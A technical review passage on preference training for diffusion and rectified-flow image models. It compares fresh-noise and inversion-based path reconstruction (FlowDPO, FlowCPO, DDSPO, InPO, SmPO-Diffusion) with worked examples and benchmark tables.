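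With a deterministic sampler, q can never match the path posterior, which is a single point. Yet fresh noise can still give the right probability for an image, as Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, prove for straight-line mixing. Apart from an entropy term and a small correction near t = 0, they find that

−log p_θ(x_0) = ∫ average of ⟨velocity gap, score gap⟩ dt

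The average is over fresh noise. The velocity gap is the network's error, v_θ(x_t) − (x_T − x_0). A score is the gradient of a log-density, and the score gap is the difference at x_t between the score of the noised image x_0 and the score of the states the model passes through at time t. FlowDPO uses a weighted squared velocity gap instead of the product of the velocity and score gaps. These are equal if the score gap equals the weight times the velocity gap.

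A perfectly trained flow satisfies that condition with the weight (1−t)/t, but generally not with the equal weights of ordinary flow training. In tests on distributions with known densities, the (1−t)/t weight cut the average error in −log p_θ(x_0) from 0.80 to 0.22 in one dimension and from 19.4 to 3.0 in 32 dimensions.

During training, no weight works in general. Han, Sun and Lin demonstrate this by adding a rotation of strength a to a two-dimensional flow. The states rotate around the origin on their way to the image, but the distribution at every time stays the same, so the true log-ratio is zero for every output. But the fresh-noise estimate at x_0 = 0 is about −a²/3. The rotation changes only the path to each output, yet it appears in the loss as a fall in probability.

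Such errors do not necessarily prevent learning. In reinforcement learning experiments that used the same kind of ratio, Han, Sun and Lin reached a reward of 0.91 in 32 dimensions even though the average error in the log-ratio was about 1,383. The reference in these experiments was an older copy of the model. Runs that kept it fixed never reached a reward of 0.90, while many that regularly refreshed it did. DPO also keeps its reference fixed. It uses the ratio differently, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to watch how far the model has moved from its reference.

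### Bias and variance

Even when fresh noise gives the right answer on average, a single draw may be far off. In the one-step example at b = 1, the true margin is 0.500 and the bias is only 0.007, but the estimate from one independent draw for each output has a standard deviation of 0.54.

Some of that scatter would remain even with the correct paths, because many starting points can lead to the same output. Single draws from the exact path posterior would still have a standard deviation of 0.35. A deterministic sampler has only one true state at each t, so all the scatter over ε comes from the reconstruction.

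Lai and colleagues recommend mixing the same ε into both images to reduce variance, which takes little extra compute. In the one-step example, this cuts the standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.09 and leaves the average unchanged. The winner and the loser share much of the random part, and that shared part cancels in the margin.

Further training affects the two problems differently. At b = 1.5, the standard deviation is 2.2 with independent noise and 0.63 with shared noise, while the bias has grown to −0.22. Averaging nine draws with shared noise would reduce the standard deviation to about the size of the bias, but averaging does not reduce the bias.

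A real image model has another source of variance, because the loss estimates the whole sum from one random step. It multiplies that step's D_t by T, and D_t can differ greatly between steps. Sharing ε does not reduce this variance.

### States the model never visited

Critics object that fresh noise gives credit to the wrong states. People preferred an image that came from one starting noise, but training rewards the model for moving towards that image from many other starting noises. Kim and colleagues argue that the resulting targets depend on the finished image and do not reflect the model's actual denoising path.

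The objection is weaker for a sampler that adds noise, because the model could have reached the same image by many paths. If the conditions for exactness hold, rebuilding the path with fresh noise gives a proper sample from those paths, even if its states did not occur in the run that made the image.

The objection is much stronger for a deterministic sampler. For example, if a perfectly trained rectified flow has noise and images that are both single numbers from N(0, 1), its paths are x_t = √((1−t)² + t²) x_0, so an output of 2 started at 2 and passed through 1.41 halfway. A path rebuilt with fresh noise can start anywhere, and its halfway state has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise drawn is −0.5, training treats 2 as the output from a starting point where the model would generate −0.5.

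This matters even though the special weight (1−t)/t makes the probability of every output exactly right for this flow. Suppose that an update adds a small amount a(t) x to the velocity. The true log-probability of x_0 changes by (1 − x_0²) times the integral of a(t), so a nudge counts equally at every time. The fresh-noise estimate multiplies the nudge at time t by

2(1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²)

which is 2 at the image end, 1 halfway and 0 at the noise end. With equal weights the factor is 2t(1−t)/((1−t)² + t²), which is 0 at both ends and 1 halfway. Every nudge has the right sign in this example, so training still moves the right way. But it misjudges which parts of the path matter, and does so from the first update.

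Kim and colleagues tried to improve credit assignment by changing the training target. Their method, DDSPO, still adds fresh noise to stored images, but it compares the network's predictions with those of a "winning" and a "losing" model instead of with the noise itself. One variant uses the reference model for both, giving it the original prompt for the winning prediction and a damaged prompt for the losing one. They generated images for 200,000 prompts, damaging each prompt by deleting 40% to 70% of its tokens, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same pairs with each method.

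| Method | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.425 | 0.315 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 |

T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, tests whether images follow compositional prompts. The gain over Diffusion-DPO is modest and cannot come from better states, because both methods build x_t in the same way. A model's prediction is a less noisy target than a single random ε, and DDSPO's targets include information from the damaged prompt that the Diffusion-DPO loss does not use. The experiment shows that better targets can help, but it does not measure how much harm the wrong states do.

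On Pick-a-Pic, DDSPO used two target models, one fine-tuned on winners and the other on losers. It raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.14 to 21.50, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 21.34. The same confounds apply, and fine-tuning the target models takes extra compute.

### FlowCPO: matching distributions instead of scoring images

Han, Liao and colleagues avoid the problem of estimating a log-ratio for each image. They describe two target distributions: what the reference model generates, reweighted towards preferred outputs, and the same reweighted towards rejected ones. Training should then make one model distribution match the first and another match the second. The objective is a sum of two forward KL divergences, which put the target distribution first and so average over stored images rather than new samples:

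KL(preferred target ‖ preferred branch) + λ KL(rejected target ‖ rejected branch)

Both branches come from a single trainable velocity v_θ and a slowly moving average of its past versions, v_old. With a mixing coefficient γ,

preferred branch: μ = (1−γ) v_old + γ v_θ
rejected branch: ν = (1+γ) v_old − γ v_θ

The branches lie on opposite sides of v_old, so fitting ν to the losers pushes v_θ away from them. The FlowCPO loss adds the two ordinary flow-matching errors, using fresh noise for both images:

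‖μ(x_t^w) − (x_T − x_0^w)‖² + λ ‖ν(x_t^l) − (x_T − x_0^l)‖²

#### What the theorem covers

The theorem bounds the sum of divergences by this loss, averaged over the data, plus a constant. The proof starts from the product of the velocity gap and the score gap, averaged over the whole distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the product of the flow-matching error and the mean squared score gap. If the mean squared score gap never exceeds some number C_s, the square root is at most the flow-matching error plus C_s/4.

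The theorem's conditions are demanding. The mixing must be linear and the starting noise Gaussian. The velocity at the origin, its derivatives and the gradient of its divergence must stay within fixed limits for all weights that training could reach. The images must have finite variance, and the score of the noised data must stay bounded on average down to t = 0. Lai and colleagues note that the score can change very rapidly near t = 0 if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. A finite set of stored images fails this last condition because its noised distribution shrinks to isolated points as t approaches 0, so the theorem has to be about an idealised smooth distribution underlying the dataset.

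Even where the conditions hold, the constant may be large, because its derivation contains exponentials of the limit on the velocity's derivative. If the bound is loose, a divergence can rise while the loss falls. The two branches also cannot generally both fit their targets, because they always average to v_old, and a perfect fit requires v_old to lie exactly midway between the two correct velocities. Finally, the theorem applies to the branches, but the algorithm returns v_θ, which equals the preferred branch only when γ = 1. At the default γ = 0.5, v_θ lies beyond that branch, at 2μ − v_old.

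#### How different the update is

FlowCPO needs no path posterior for its stated objective. Matching a distribution by regression on noised samples is what pre-training does, and that never requires the path by which a particular image arose. The training update, however, is closer to FlowDPO than the derivation suggests. For λ = 1, Han, Liao and colleagues prove that

FlowCPO loss = γ × (winner's flow error − loser's flow error) + γ(γ−1) × (distance from v_old on winners) + γ(γ+1) × (distance from v_old on losers) + constant

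where the distances are mean squared differences between v_θ and v_old. The bracket in the first term is FlowDPO without its sigmoid and reference model. At the start of training v_θ equals v_old, so the distance terms have zero gradient, and the first update points in the same direction as FlowDPO's with equal time weights. Any misplaced credit from fresh noise is therefore present in FlowCPO from the outset. The distance terms begin to matter only as v_θ moves ahead of its average.

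For a fixed v_old, the FlowCPO loss cannot fall below zero. The simplified FlowDPO loss can fall without limit whenever the network is flexible enough and winners and losers have different distributions. Both densities integrate to one, so noised losers must be more common than noised winners somewhere, and a larger error there always lowers the loss. The log-sigmoid in the full FlowDPO loss gives it a floor of zero, but the loss approaches that floor as the loser's error grows, so some incentive to denoise losers badly always remains.

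#### What the experiments found

Han, Liao and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training a separate model for each task. For in-domain data, the frozen reference model generated 16 images per prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest automatic scores became the winner and loser. The out-of-domain data were about 10,000 public pairs made by other models, including FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. All the figures below use a guidance scale of 3, and those for trained models are averages over five runs. OCR measures whether text in the image is correct.

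| Training | GenEval, in-domain | OCR, in-domain | GenEval, out-of-domain | OCR, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| FlowCPO (γ = 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

FlowCPO clearly leads in-domain and did less damage to abilities outside the training target. When both were trained for general preferences, FlowDPO fell to 0.39 on GenEval, while FlowCPO scored 0.65. But every method in the comparison adds fresh noise to finished images, so the results favour FlowCPO's loss but don't measure path error.

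FlowCPO's advantage mostly disappears when the training images come from other models. Training on winners alone then beats it on OCR and on several of the learned preference scores, including ImageReward. FlowCPO's derivation assumes that the stored winners and losers come from reweighted versions of the reference model's distribution. Images from other generators violate that assumption, so the method replaces its dependence on the path posterior with a more direct dependence on where the images came from.

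## Running the sampler backwards and the errors this makes

Inversion runs a deterministic sampler backwards from an image to estimate the one starting noise from which the sampler would produce it. A path rebuilt with fresh noise almost never starts from that noise. Researchers developed inversion mainly for editing photographs, because they could reuse the recovered noise with a changed prompt to generate an edited version of the picture. InPO, SmPO-Diffusion and Inversion-DPO later applied it to preference training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe all three methods in *Inversion-DPO*.

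### Why the backward step needs a guess

The DDIM step with σ_t = 0 becomes simpler after a change of scale. Let y_t = x_t/√α_t be the rescaled state and s_t = √(1/α_t − 1) the ratio of noise to signal. Then

y_{t−1} = y_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t, t)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the exact backward step:

y_t = y_{t−1} + (s_t − s_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t, t)

The trouble is that x_t now appears on both sides. Computing it requires the network's output on x_t, which is the very state we are looking for. DDIM inversion gets round this by running the network on the state it already has:

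y_t ≈ y_{t−1} + (s_t − s_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t−1)

*InvAD* (2025) derives the same formula as an Euler step on the differential equation dy = ε_θ ds. An Euler step follows the slope at the start of an interval all the way across it. The sampler starts at the noisy end and inversion starts at the clean end, so the two use different slopes for the same interval. In the original units, the resulting error in x_t is

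√α_t (s_t − s_{t−1}) [ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t−1)]

Suppose images are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1). A perfect network then predicts the noise as √(1−α_t) x_t. If the sampler takes one step from α_t = 0.36 to α_{t−1} = 0.64, starting at x_t = 1, the network predicts noise of 0.8. This implies a clean image of (1 − 0.8 × 0.8)/0.6 = 0.6, so the sampler moves to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

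When inversion starts from 0.96, the network predicts only 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576. The implied clean image is 0.768, so inversion gives 0.6 × 0.768 + 0.8 × 0.576 = 0.922. This is 0.078 below the true state, even though the network is perfect.

### How the errors build up

Both factors in the error shrink as the steps get smaller, so halving the step size cuts each local error to about a quarter. There are then twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves. Errors also carry forward, because each backward step starts from the slightly wrong state the previous one produced.

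In the example, suppose the noise levels are spaced so that every sampling step shrinks the state by the same factor. After a full run from noise to image and back, the recovered noise is 22% too small with 10 steps, 4.8% with 50 and 2.4% with 100.

In real networks, the error is concentrated in the first few backward steps. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, generated 4,000 images in 50 steps with each of two ImageNet models and saved the sampler's predictions. They then measured the error of each backward step from the true preceding state, so that earlier errors did not carry over. The first five steps away from the image produced between 45% and 61% of the total error, depending on the model and the part of the image. Smooth areas such as sky were affected most.

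Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion*, found a related pattern in the part of the error that depends only on the noise schedule. This part is large near the image, drops quickly and rises again towards pure noise. They moved steps to where it is large. On 1,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 steps, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher means a closer copy) of plain DDIM inversion from 20.07 to 20.21 decibels. The gain is small, perhaps because the schedule doesn't reflect how fast the network's predictions change.

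### Three tests of a recovered path

Researchers judge inversion with three tests. The return test runs the sampler forward from the recovered noise and compares the result with the original image. The Gaussian test checks whether the recovered noise looks like independent random draws. The match test compares the recovered noise with the noise that produced the image, which is possible only if someone saved that noise.

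For preference training on a model's own images, the match test comes closest to measuring path error because, until the weights change, the path posterior consists only of the path the model took. But most papers on inversion come from image editing, where the main goal is to reproduce the original accurately, so they mostly report the return test.

### Guidance

Text-to-image systems rarely use the network's prompted prediction as it stands. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

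ε_guided = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

At a guidance scale of w = 1, the guided prediction equals the prompted prediction. A common setting is 7.5. The scale multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so it also multiplies any change in that difference between neighbouring states. The inversion error depends on such changes.

Staniszewski and colleagues inverted and regenerated images with Stable Diffusion XL, using the same scale in both directions. LPIPS is a learned measure of visible difference that is zero for identical images. The last column shows the average of the strongest correlations between nearby values in the recovered noise, which is 0.115 for freshly drawn noise.

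| Guidance scale | LPIPS after the return | Correlation in the recovered noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.582 | 0.174 |

The return error grows almost sixfold while the correlation barely changes, so checking only whether the noise looks Gaussian would miss nearly all of the added error.

Null-text inversion, introduced in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023), deals with this by adjusting the sampler. As described in *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024), the method inverts the image at a guidance scale of 1, saves every state, and then regenerates the image at 7.5. At each step, gradient descent changes the numerical code for the empty prompt until the sampler's output is close to the saved state.

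*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips the optimisation by replacing the empty prompt with the real one. The two predictions are then identical, so the term in brackets is zero and the sampler behaves as it would at a scale of 1, whatever w is.

Both methods can improve the reconstruction of the original image without bringing the recovered noise any closer to the noise that was used, because they adjust the forward run to fit the inverted path. Preference training must therefore choose between inverting a guided sampler's image at a guidance scale of 1, which gives a fairly accurate path for the wrong sampler, and inverting it at the original scale, which targets the right path but tends to produce large errors. Pick-a-Pic's images were made at varying scales, so no single setting suits them all.

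### Solving the backward step by repetition

Fixed-point iteration can also solve the exact backward step. It starts with a guess for x_t, runs the network on that guess to compute a new x_t, and repeats. In the numerical example, the exact equation is x_t = 0.72 + 0.28 x_t. Starting from 0.96, the next guesses are 0.989, 0.997 and 0.999, which approach the true value of 1. Each pass leaves 28% of the previous error because the right-hand side has a slope of 0.28. If the slope were greater than 1, the guesses would move away from the solution.

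Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) built *ReNoise* on this idea. Its estimates do not always improve from one pass to the next, so it averages several of them. It also adjusts the predicted noise to make its statistics closer to Gaussian, because the researchers found that accurate inversion alone left noise that made editing difficult. They acknowledge that the iteration is not guaranteed to converge. In a check on 32 images, successive estimates got closer together. This is evidence that the estimates converge, though not necessarily to the state that the sampler passed through.

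More passes help only up to a point. In *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) inverted 4,498 photographs with Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 1. Plain DDIM inversion gave an LPIPS of 0.314. One extra pass per step reduced it to 0.225 and three reduced it to 0.199, but a fourth raised it to 0.201.

The paper's own method needs only one network evaluation per step. The finished image is known during inversion, so the only unknown in x_t is the error in the network's guess at that image. The method reuses this error from the previous step, which gave an LPIPS of 0.205.

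With a fixed number of evaluations, making more passes per step means taking fewer and larger steps. When Staniszewski and colleagues limited every method to about 50 evaluations on images that Stable Diffusion XL had generated, ReNoise had a worse PSNR than plain inversion, at 25.6 decibels or less against 27.6. Its best LPIPS was only slightly better, at 0.09 against 0.10.

### A good copy from the wrong noise

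Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, ran the match test directly. They drew noise, generated images from it in 50 DDIM steps and then tried to recover the noise. Their models work on pixels and take no prompt, so neither guidance nor image compression affects the results. The table gives mean squared errors for faces (CelebA) and bedrooms (LSUN). AIDI is another fixed-point method.

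| Method | Noise error, faces | Image error, faces | Noise error, bedrooms | Image error, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.029 | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| AIDI | 0.879 | 0.00002 | 0.151 | 0.0001 |
| ReNoise | 0.879 | 0.00002 | 0.151 | 0.0002 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.239 | 0.00002 | 0.092 | 0.0001 |

Guessing zero everywhere would give a noise error of about 1, because the noise has variance 1. On faces, AIDI and ReNoise reconstruct the image almost perfectly, but the noise they recover is only slightly more accurate than that guess. Plain inversion recovers more accurate noise, even though its reconstructions are more than a thousand times worse.

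Zeng and colleagues' figures show this reversal only for faces, although they present it as a general pattern. On the bedroom and church datasets, the fixed-point methods recover the noise better than plain inversion, though still far from exactly.

They also generated images from a point halfway between the true and the recovered noise. If the two noises were nearly the same, the image would hardly change. On faces, the error at the halfway point was 1.30 for ReNoise, 0.45 for plain inversion and 0.14 for their own method.

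That method uses gradient descent for the first backward step, searching for the x_1 that the sampler would turn into the image, and fixed-point iteration for the rest. Its success fits the finding that much of the error arises in the steps nearest the image. The method takes 76 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for plain inversion. Inverting the roughly 1.03 million distinct images in Pick-a-Pic v2 on a single card would therefore take about two and a half years instead of 18 days, and larger text-to-image models would take longer.

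#### Why the return test misses this

The recovered noise can be wrong even if the sampler reproduces the image almost perfectly from it, because the sampler can shrink differences. Suppose that a pixel in a plain background has a variance of 0.01 across images. The ideal flow divides the noise for that pixel by 10, so if inversion gets the noise wrong by 0.5, the pixel changes by only 0.05, and the squared error falls by a factor of 100. A perfect reproduction would prove that the noise is right under the ideal differential equation, where each image has exactly one starting noise.

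*Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) cites a proof that the map from noise to image tends to magnify small disturbances in high dimensions. The proof concerns an average over directions, so the map can still shrink disturbances strongly in some directions.

A real sampler also takes finite steps, and a large step can map two different states to the same state. This can happen when the slope in the fixed-point equation exceeds 1 somewhere, because the equation may then have several solutions. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the DDIM step is one-to-one.

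#### Samplers that are reversible by design

Some methods replace the sampler with one that can be reversed exactly. EDICT carries two copies of the state and updates each using the network's output on the other, so the input the network needs is still available when the sampler runs backwards. BDIA and BELM, which Chen and colleagues group with EDICT, get a similar effect by computing each state from more than one neighbouring state. The reversible solver that Hu and colleagues used for robot controllers also keeps an extra state.

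Apart from rounding error, the algebra of these schemes guarantees that they return to the starting image. This would hold even if the network had random weights, so a perfect return is no evidence that the model would take that path. The schemes recover a true path only if the same scheme generated the image and every final state it needs was saved. If ordinary DDIM made the image, EDICT finds the path that EDICT would have taken. Staniszewski and colleagues mention a method by Hong and colleagues that keeps the original sampler (one of the DPM-Solver family) and solves an optimisation problem at each backward step. Unlike the other schemes, it aims to recover the path the image came from.

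The return test is even less informative for a sampler that adds noise, because any sequence of states that ends at the image can pass it, even one made with fresh noise. Subtracting the network's predicted mean from the next state at each step leaves a remainder that can be treated as the noise the sampler added. Replaying these remainders reproduces the image exactly. Garibi and colleagues use a weaker version of this correction because the full one made images harder to edit.

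### Traces of the image in the noise

Recovered noise often contains a faint outline of the picture. Staniszewski and colleagues found this in all seven diffusion models they tested, though only weakly in one trained on faces. With Stable Diffusion XL, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.87 in smooth areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. The sampler starts from independent noise, so preference training on a path with such an outline uses states that the model would hardly ever produce.

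Using more, smaller steps reduces the outline but doesn't remove it. On a correlation score where true noise gets 0.039, the image model DiT scored 0.297 with 10 steps, 0.144 with 50 and 0.065 with 1,000. DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels, still scored 0.249 with 1,000 steps. ReNoise's Gaussian correction helped only a little on Stable Diffusion XL, and Zeng and colleagues also found that such corrections had little effect.

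A cruder remedy that works better is to replace the first of 50 backward steps with fresh noise and invert from there. When Staniszewski and colleagues did this with DeepFloyd IF, the correlation fell from 0.643 to 0.057, close to the level of true noise, and the average pixel error of the regenerated image fell from 0.073 to 0.069. With DiT, the correlation fell from 0.159 to 0.038, but the pixel error rose from 0.052 to 0.070.

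The noise now looks right, but part of it is new, so it cannot be an exact copy of the noise that made the image. Replacing all 50 steps amounts to the fresh-noise method of Diffusion-DPO, which gives perfectly Gaussian noise unrelated to the original.

### Rectified flow

For rectified flow, the usual backward step adds the velocity at the current state, multiplied by the step size:

x_{t+h} ≈ x_t + h v_θ(x_t, t)

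The backward step uses the velocity at one end of the interval, while the sampler uses the velocity at the other. A trained model's paths curve, so the two velocities differ, and this causes an error just as it does in DDIM.

In the earlier example of a perfectly trained flow between N(0, 1) noise and N(0, 1) images, an output of 2 ideally comes from a starting noise of 2. A sampler with 10 equal steps shrinks its input slightly, so it needs a starting noise of 2.28 to produce 2. Simple inversion with 10 steps also shrinks its input, so it returns 1.76 instead of 2.28. With 50 steps, the sampler needs a starting noise of 2.05, and simple inversion returns 1.95.

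A more accurate solver would bring the answer closer to 2, which removes only about half of the error. To recover the original noise, inversion has to undo the steps the sampler took, including their inaccuracy. This requires knowing which solver produced the image and how many steps it used.

Staniszewski and colleagues also tested FLUX.1, a large rectified flow model, with 50 steps each way. Its straighter paths evidently did not eliminate the errors. The regenerated images had an LPIPS of 0.16, and the correlation in the recovered noise was 0.27, against 0.14 for true noise. The average error per noise value was 0.31 in smooth areas and 0.26 elsewhere. When they generated images from the recovered noise with a new prompt, a score for how well the images matched that prompt fell from 81 to 56.

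### Images the model did not make

A photograph has no starting noise, and the starting noise of an image from another generator belongs to a different model, so the match test has nothing suitable to compare with. Even if Pick-a-Pic had saved the noise behind its Stable Diffusion XL images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a smaller grid of values and would turn that noise into different images.

Inversion can still have a well-defined answer. Following the ideal differential equation backwards from any image leads to the noise from which the current model would produce that image, as the path posterior requires.

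However, the correct path may be very unlikely. Suppose that a model's outputs follow N(0, 0.25), so that the ideal flow halves the noise. A foreign output of 2 inverts to a starting noise of 4, and a standard Gaussian draw falls that far from zero only about once in 16,000 times. The inversion is exact, so a better solver won't make the noise more typical. The unusual value comes from source mismatch. This makes the Gaussian test ambiguous for foreign images, since unusual noise may be either an inversion error or the correct result. Forcing such noise to look typical could move the path further from the posterior.

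The network also has to make predictions for states unlike those it was trained on, which is partly why Sun and colleagues call the inversion of arbitrary real images ill-posed. Staniszewski and colleagues tested plain inversion with Stable Diffusion XL on the model's own images and measured an LPIPS of 0.10. Chen and colleagues measured 0.31 on photographs with the same model and method. Both used 50 steps and a guidance scale of 1. The true difference is probably smaller, because the test sets differ and photographs lose some detail in the model's image compressor even without inversion.

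Images from a closely related model may be easier to invert. Staniszewski and colleagues cite work showing that diffusion models trained on similar data learn nearly the same map from noise to image, even when their architectures differ. In their own training runs, the broad layout produced from a given noise settled early in training and changed little afterwards. Inverting a Dreamlike image with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from which Dreamlike was fine-tuned, might therefore recover something close to the original noise, if the sampler and guidance scale also match. There is less reason to expect a typical path for a Stable Diffusion XL image, and the return test cannot distinguish the two cases.

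## Preference training on inverted paths

In 2025, three methods replaced Diffusion-DPO's freshly sampled noise with noise computed by inverting the stored image. InPO and SmPO-Diffusion invert each image to one randomly chosen noise level and train on the resulting state. Inversion-DPO continues to the starting noise and trains on every state along the way. All three papers report higher scores than Diffusion-DPO's. But they also changed the starting weights, the labels or the amount of training per image, and the tests that come closest to isolating the effect of the inverted path show smaller gains.

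### InPO treats each state as one step from the image

Since every noise prediction implies a clean image x̂_0, Lu and colleagues treat the network as a generator that can go from any x_t to an image in a single step, and they apply DPO to that generator. Their reward belongs to the pair (x_0, x_t) instead of a whole path, so the margin needs this log-ratio for each image:

log p_θ(x_0, x_t)/p_ref(x_0, x_t) = log p_θ(x_0 | x_t)/p_ref(x_0 | x_t) + log p_θ(x_t)/p_ref(x_t)

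The ratio containing x_0 compares how close the two models' one-step predictions come to the stored image. The ratio p_θ(x_t)/p_ref(x_t) measures how much more often the current model passes through x_t than the reference model does, and computing it takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues drop it by assuming that both models reach x_t equally often. This is true at the start of training, when the models are identical, and always true at t = T, where both draw from the same noise. The assumption is weakest near the finished image, where x_t is almost the same as x_0, so the dropped term is almost the entire log-ratio that DPO uses.

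One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a preference pair and a random t.
2. Invert both images to noise level t, by default with ten inversion steps and no prompt.
3. For each image, compute the noise that connects it to the state: τ = (x_t − √α_t x_0) / √(1−α_t).
4. Run the current and reference models on both states, this time with the prompt, and measure how far each prediction is from τ.
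5. Put the four squared errors into the loss and update the current model.

The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, and rearranging the definition of τ gives the ordinary mixing formula. InPO is therefore Diffusion-DPO with computed noise τ in place of the random ε. Lu and colleagues make the same connection and call random noise a rough approximation of their computed noise.

#### The state that inversion finds

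The single-step view and inversion lead to different states. Suppose again that images are single numbers from N(0, 1), that the network is perfect and that α_t = 0.25. With very small steps, the deterministic sampler leaves a number unchanged, so an image of 2 passed through x_t = 2, and accurate inversion recovers that state. The network's one-step guess from there is only 1, because it averages over all the images that could have produced x_t when noised. The single-step view needs a guess of 2, which requires x_t = 4, four standard deviations from the mean of the sampler's states.

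In their supplement, Lu and colleagues mention that fixed-point iteration or gradient descent could solve the one-step equation directly, but they describe both as slower and less effective than inversion. In the example, a perfect solver would return 4, so inversion may work better because it solves a different equation.

The training signal also comes from the gap between the guess and the image. At x_t = 2, τ is 1.15, while the perfect network predicts 1.73. Training on this image as a winner lowers the prediction, which spreads the model's outputs further from zero and makes 2 more likely. Training on a winner of 0.5 also spreads the outputs, but this makes 0.5 less likely.

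Fresh noise gives the correct direction in both cases. If all noise predictions at this level shrink by a small fraction k, the true log-probability of an image changes in proportion to x_0² − 1. The average squared error falls by 0.375k(x_0² − 1) with fresh noise and by 0.5k x_0² at the inverted state. The −1 term, which is missing at the inverted state, arises because spreading the outputs lowers their density. Detecting this effect requires states scattered around the path rather than a single state.

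The constant cancels in a preference pair, so the margin between winner and loser still has the right sign here. A real network may stretch the space more around some images than others, in which case the missing part would not cancel.

### SmPO-Diffusion adds a correction pass and softer labels

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), from largely the same team, also inverts to one random noise level but adds a correction. After a few inversion steps, the method runs the network on the resulting state and uses the prediction to recompute the last step. This is a single pass of the fixed-point iteration used in ReNoise.

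SmPO-Diffusion also changes the labels. Ordinary preference labels treat a narrow choice the same as a clear one, even though people often disagree about similar images. SmPO-Diffusion uses PickScore to estimate the probability h that people would prefer the winner. It then averages the log-probabilities of the two images with weights h and 1 − h, which multiplies the preference margin by 2h − 1. A pair with h = 0.9 keeps 80% of its margin, and an evenly matched pair contributes nothing to training.

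These smoothed labels are unrelated to the path, but they complicate the results because PickScore is also one of the scores the researchers use to compare the finished models.

### How much the inverted path adds

Lu and colleagues tested variations of InPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating images for 3,200 prompts from the HPS test set. The table gives median scores, multiplied by 100. The fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO figures come from the supplement. "Fine-tuned" means the model was first trained only on the winning images in Pick-a-Pic.

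| Training | Starting weights | PickScore | HPS | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | base | 20.719 | 26.647 | – |
| Winners only | base | 21.647 | 28.032 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | base | 21.274 | 27.428 | 204.8 |
| InPO, 10 inversion steps | base | 21.763 | 28.237 | 57.6 |
| InPO, 3 inversion steps | fine-tuned | 21.833 | 28.508 | 36 |
| InPO, 5 inversion steps | fine-tuned | 21.845 | 28.432 | 43.2 |
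| InPO, 10 inversion steps | fine-tuned | 21.894 | 28.523 | 57.6 |
| InPO, 30 inversion steps | fine-tuned | 21.957 | 28.568 | 136 |

The standard version of InPO, with 10 steps and fine-tuned weights, beats Diffusion-DPO by 0.620 on PickScore, but simply fine-tuning on the winners beats Diffusion-DPO by 0.373. Lu and colleagues fine-tune first to reduce the mismatch between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a dataset of images from other models, so the part of the gain that comes from fine-tuning is not evidence about the effect of the inverted path.

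The fairer comparison starts both methods from the base model. InPO still leads by 0.489 on PickScore and 0.809 on HPS, which is the best evidence for inversion in these experiments. However, the training runs also differed in batch size, since InPO trained for 400 updates with batches of 1,024 pairs, half the batch size of Diffusion-DPO. Lu and colleagues otherwise kept the settings largely the same.

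Inverted noise is also less random than fresh noise, and a less random target can speed up learning whether or not it comes from the right path. Running Diffusion-DPO with the same fresh noise for the winner and the loser would be a useful control, because it also reduces variance but without inversion.

#### More inversion steps

If an accurate path helps, more inversion steps should help too. PickScore rises with every increase in steps, but using 30 steps instead of 3 adds only 0.124 and takes almost four times the computing time. A path rebuilt in three steps must be crude, yet it already gives much of the benefit. Assuming the starting weights match the winners-only model in the table, InPO raises PickScore by 0.186 with 3 steps and by 0.310 with 30.

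These differences are also close in size to the effects of ordinary tuning. Raising β from 2,000 to 3,000 lowered PickScore by 0.086, whereas cutting the inversion from 10 steps to 3 lowered it by 0.061. HPS did not rise steadily with more steps, since 5 steps scored lower than 3. The overall trend of better scores with more steps is encouraging, but repeated runs would be needed to show how much of it is noise.

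#### Guidance during inversion

InPO normally inverts without the prompt, which corresponds to a guidance scale of 0. Every other scale Lu and colleagues tried lowered all four automatic scores. PickScore was 21.894 at a scale of 0, 21.835 at 1, 21.712 at 5 and 21.742 at 7.5.

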